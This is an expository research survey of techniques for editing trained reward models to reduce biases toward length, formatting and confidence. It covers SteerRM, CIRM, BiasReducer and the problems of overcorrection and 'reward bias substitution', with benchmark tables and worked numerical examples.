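### Editing a finished reward model

Two methods from 2026 change how an existing reward model scores answers without retraining it. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of the features correspond to something recognisable, such as the asterisks that mark bold text. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and copy each one without the formatting. They identified the ten features whose activity was most strongly and consistently higher in the formatted versions, and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer.

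Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, present CIRM, a method that works on individual neurons. They find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. During scoring, they hold each of these neurons at its median activity over 500 examples, so it no longer varies between answers. The edits affect less than 2% of neurons.

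Both groups used RM-Bench, where the right answer is more elaborate than the wrong one in easy comparisons and less elaborate in hard ones. The table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for these methods and some alternatives the researchers tested.

| Repair | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerRM | Average of six | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 |
| Subtracting the average effect of formatting | Skywork (2024) | −68.1 | −20.9 | +34.2 |
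| SteerRM with features chosen on Skywork | Tülu 3 | −37.7 | −10.4 | +28.4 |
| CIRM | GRM (2B) | −0.5 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| CIRM | FsfairX (7B) | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Length penalty | FsfairX (7B) | −6.0 | +1.4 | +9.7 |
| Regression on length | FsfairX (7B) | −28.8 | −1.6 | +30.3 |

A reward model's easy score can fall without damage, because a model that favours elaborate answers gets many easy comparisons right for the wrong reason. A successful repair should lower its easy score and raise its hard one. The normal comparisons, where the styles match, are a better check for damage. SteerRM lowered the normal score by about one point.

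Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder edit, subtracting the average difference in internal activity between formatted and plain answers, which did much more harm. The Skywork model then scored 20.8% on the easy comparisons and 81.5% on the hard ones, so it now strongly favored plain answers. Its score on normal comparisons fell to 54.0%, close to guessing, which suggests that the subtraction also removed information about content. Editing one reward model using features chosen on another could also damage it. The Tülu 3 reward model lost ten points on normal comparisons when edited using Skywork's features but only 0.2 when edited using its own, perhaps because it uses some of Skywork's features to judge clarity.

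CIRM did little damage on this benchmark, but it also had little effect. It had more effect when Shinoda and colleagues used GRM to label answers and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the labels with DPO. CIRM raised the Llama model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.5% to 41.9% without shortening its answers. A plain length penalty raised that rate to 44.5% and made the answers 28% shorter, but the uncontrolled win rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%. Whether that fall counts as damage depends on whether length was a confounder or a mediator, which can't be determined from a win rate.

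### When the correction goes too far

In that experiment, a length penalty of only 0.001 points per character reduced the share of labelled pairs in which GRM preferred the longer answer from 55% to 26%. This replaced a bias toward longer answers with a bias toward shorter ones.

Some newer reward models have this opposite bias before anyone applies a penalty. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model expand them to an average of 477 words. They paired both versions with wrong solutions of about 184 words. An older model did no better than chance when the correct solution was concise and much better when it was wordy. Several newer models did worse when it was wordy, sometimes choosing a concise wrong solution over a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length,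 and seem to have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Bu and colleagues, which found that methods for separating length from quality often overcorrect and then perform poorly in use.

Their own repair calculates the average difference in internal activity between wordy and concise solutions, then removes that component from each answer's representation. Unlike Sun and colleagues' subtraction, it removes only as much of the component as each answer contains. The repair raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8% when reward models picked the best of 64 mathematics solutions, but lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

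The same correction improved one reward model's calibration and worsened another's. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between a model's preference for confident statements and its ability to answer the question correctly. The correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The second model's response to confident wording apparently contained useful information, which the correction removed. At half strength, the correction left that model's correlation at 0.35.

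The technique failed on sycophancy. The researchers couldn't make reward models favor users' wrong suggestions less without also making them favor right ones less, or causing some other loss. They grouped the preference for particular models' writing styles with sycophancy because it depends on the prompt and is entangled with content, so removing a single direction is unlikely to eliminate it.

### How suppressing length can increase confidence

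Even a repair that removes exactly the intended preference can make a trained model worse in another way. *Reward Bias Substitution* is named for cases in which correcting one bias causes training to increase another, and the answers get no better. This happens only when the features involved are correlated with each other and partly informative about quality. Length and confidence meet both conditions. Longer answers tend to sound less certain because hedges add words. Both features also carry some information about quality, so preference data alone can't show how much of a reward model's response to them is justified.

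As a simplified example, suppose length and expressed confidence each have a standard deviation of 1 across the starting model's answers, with a correlation of −0.5, and the reward model gives 0.5 points per standard deviation of confidence. If the two features follow a joint normal distribution and β is 1, the RLHF optimum shifts each feature's average by the reward per standard deviation of that feature minus half the reward per standard deviation of the other.

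| Reward per standard deviation of length | Change in average length | Change in average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | +0.75 | 0 |
| 0 (preference removed) | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| −1 (length penalised) | −1.25 | +1.0 |

Training with the original reward doesn't change the model's confidence, because the reward for length encourages hedging, which cancels the effect of the reward for confidence. Once a developer removes the reward for length, training makes the model more confident, even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed.

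The researchers tested this in the small Llama experiment mentioned earlier. The reward was the score from a recent 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, minus 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each version four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
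| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same with the penalty, so a developer who used only a multiple-choice test would have missed the drop in trivia accuracy.

It is less clear that accuracy fell because training had shifted towards confidence. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Pressure to be brief may also have made the model leave out useful working, which would be overcorrection rather than substitution. The choice of reward model could have made the damage worse, since Fein and colleagues list the same Skywork model among those that already give lower scores to wordy solutions. A penalty might do less harm to a reward model that favours padding.

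Shinoda and colleagues found a milder example. After DPO on labels from GRM, a Gemma model used an average of 0.50 exclamation marks per answer. When they added a length penalty to GRM's scores, the average rose to 0.66. But the penalty made no difference to exclamation marks with FsfairX.

A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy. *Reward Bias Substitution* analyses 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the author's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. But in the training experiment, sycophancy didn't change significantly.

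### Why tests on fixed answers miss the damage

Developers usually test a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers. The same researchers prove that no score calculated from such a set can reliably distinguish a successful repair from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They construct four starting models for which the same repair gives identical test results. After training, two of the models give better answers, though one also picks up a new bias. The other two get worse, one through substitution and one through overcorrection. The test can't detect these differences because the fixed set doesn't contain the answers that the models write after training.

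They also tested the regression on length from the table above, which estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the estimate. Across all AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four of the newer reward models now tended to score shorter ones higher, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. When one of the corrected models picked the best of several mathematics solutions, accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

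*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing a repaired reward model in best-of-n selection or a short training run, with at least two different starting models, and checking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. None of the 30 published repairs it surveyed came with all this evidence, and none of the papers measured the trained model's confidence. Five of the repairs, including length-penalised DPO, lowered quality in at least one setting. Another of the five, by Fein and colleagues, lowered quality for one reward model but improved results for the other four tested. The paper describing that repair shares three authors with *Reward Bias Substitution*.

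### Choosing corrections for each dataset

*BiasReducer* (September 2026) describes a repair that adapts to the data and changes only a reward model's final weights, which turn the representation of an answer into a score. The researchers first learn how seven features appear in the representation: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. For each feature, they then calculate a change in the weights that makes the score depend on it less, without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than two percentage points.

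For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the features by how strongly scores vary with them and by how much each correction would change the scores. It then applies up to four corrections, without using preference labels from the new data. The table gives average accuracy for five reward models. "Further training" means fine-tuning on extra preference pairs constructed to reduce bias.

| Test | Original | Further training | BiasReducer |
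|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench (superficial features) | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

Arena-StyleConflict is a set of real votes in which people preferred the shorter answer. The researchers drew its pairs from single-turn English conversations without code and left the answers unchanged. The original reward models chose the longer answer about two-thirds of the time, so their preference for elaborate answers causes errors on ordinary answers as well as artificial ones. But some of these votes reflect unusual tastes or chance, so even a reward model that predicted the average voter perfectly would get many of them wrong.

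The repair raised accuracy on this set to about chance, which is a large improvement. But the set has no votes for longer answers, so it can't show whether the repair made the model less accurate when the longer answer is preferred. The researchers also used only the hard comparisons from RM-Bench, so they would have missed a drop in accuracy on the easy ones, such as the one SteerRM had.

A training experiment gives better evidence that the repair did little harm. Claude Sonnet 5 rated answers from two small models, each trained with either an original or a repaired reward model. A Qwen model's answers averaged 285 words with the repaired reward model, compared with 331 with the original, and their quality rating was 4.53 out of 10, up from 4.29. A Llama model's answers averaged 291 words instead of 318, with no real change in quality. Both models were also less sycophantic with the repaired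 reward model. The ratings don't include stated confidence or accuracy on factual questions, the measures that revealed the damage in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

Adapting the correction to the dataset seems to help. A single correction chosen separately for each dataset raised accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict by 15.7 points, compared with 10.1 for a fixed correction chosen in advance. On JudgeBiasBench, it raised accuracy by 6.0 points, compared with 1.0 for the fixed correction. On RM-Bench, the fixed correction did slightly better.

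### Corrections that depend on the prompt

A dataset usually mixes requests that need long answers with requests that don't, and BiasReducer applies the same correction to all of them. In the hypothetical example below, extra length is valuable in explanations but worthless in answers to yes-or-no questions. The two kinds of request are equally common, and the reward model overvalues length in both. Each number is how many points a standard deviation of extra length is worth.

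| | Explanations | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| True value to the reader | 1.0 | 0 |
| Reward model | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| After removing the average effect of length | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| After removing the average excess | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| After removing the excess for each kind of request | 1.0 | 0 |

Removing the average effect of length makes length look neutral across the dataset, but the reward then undervalues useful detail in explanations. Removing only the average excess is better, though it still undervalues length in explanations and overvalues it elsewhere. Only a correction that depends on the request avoids both errors. Sun and colleagues describe the method Bu and colleagues proposed in 2025 as one of this kind, since it varies the weight on length with the context.

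Such a correction can avoid overcorrecting for length if the developer knows the first row of the table. As with style control, the developer can't get that row from votes alone. Somebody has to judge how much detail each kind of request needs, or train a model to judge it. Even a perfect correction for length wouldn't prevent substitution, as the bell-curve example showed, so the developer would also have to decide how much confidence, formatting and warmth suit each request, and check the trained model for all of them.

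A reward that gets these decisions right still responds to style, since it scores a detailed explanation above a terse one and a short answer above a padded one. The experiments support removing only specific preferences that a developer can show to be mistaken, such as a bonus for bold text when the words are identical. A reward model that ignored style altogether couldn't penalize an answer for being too long, too vague or overconfident.
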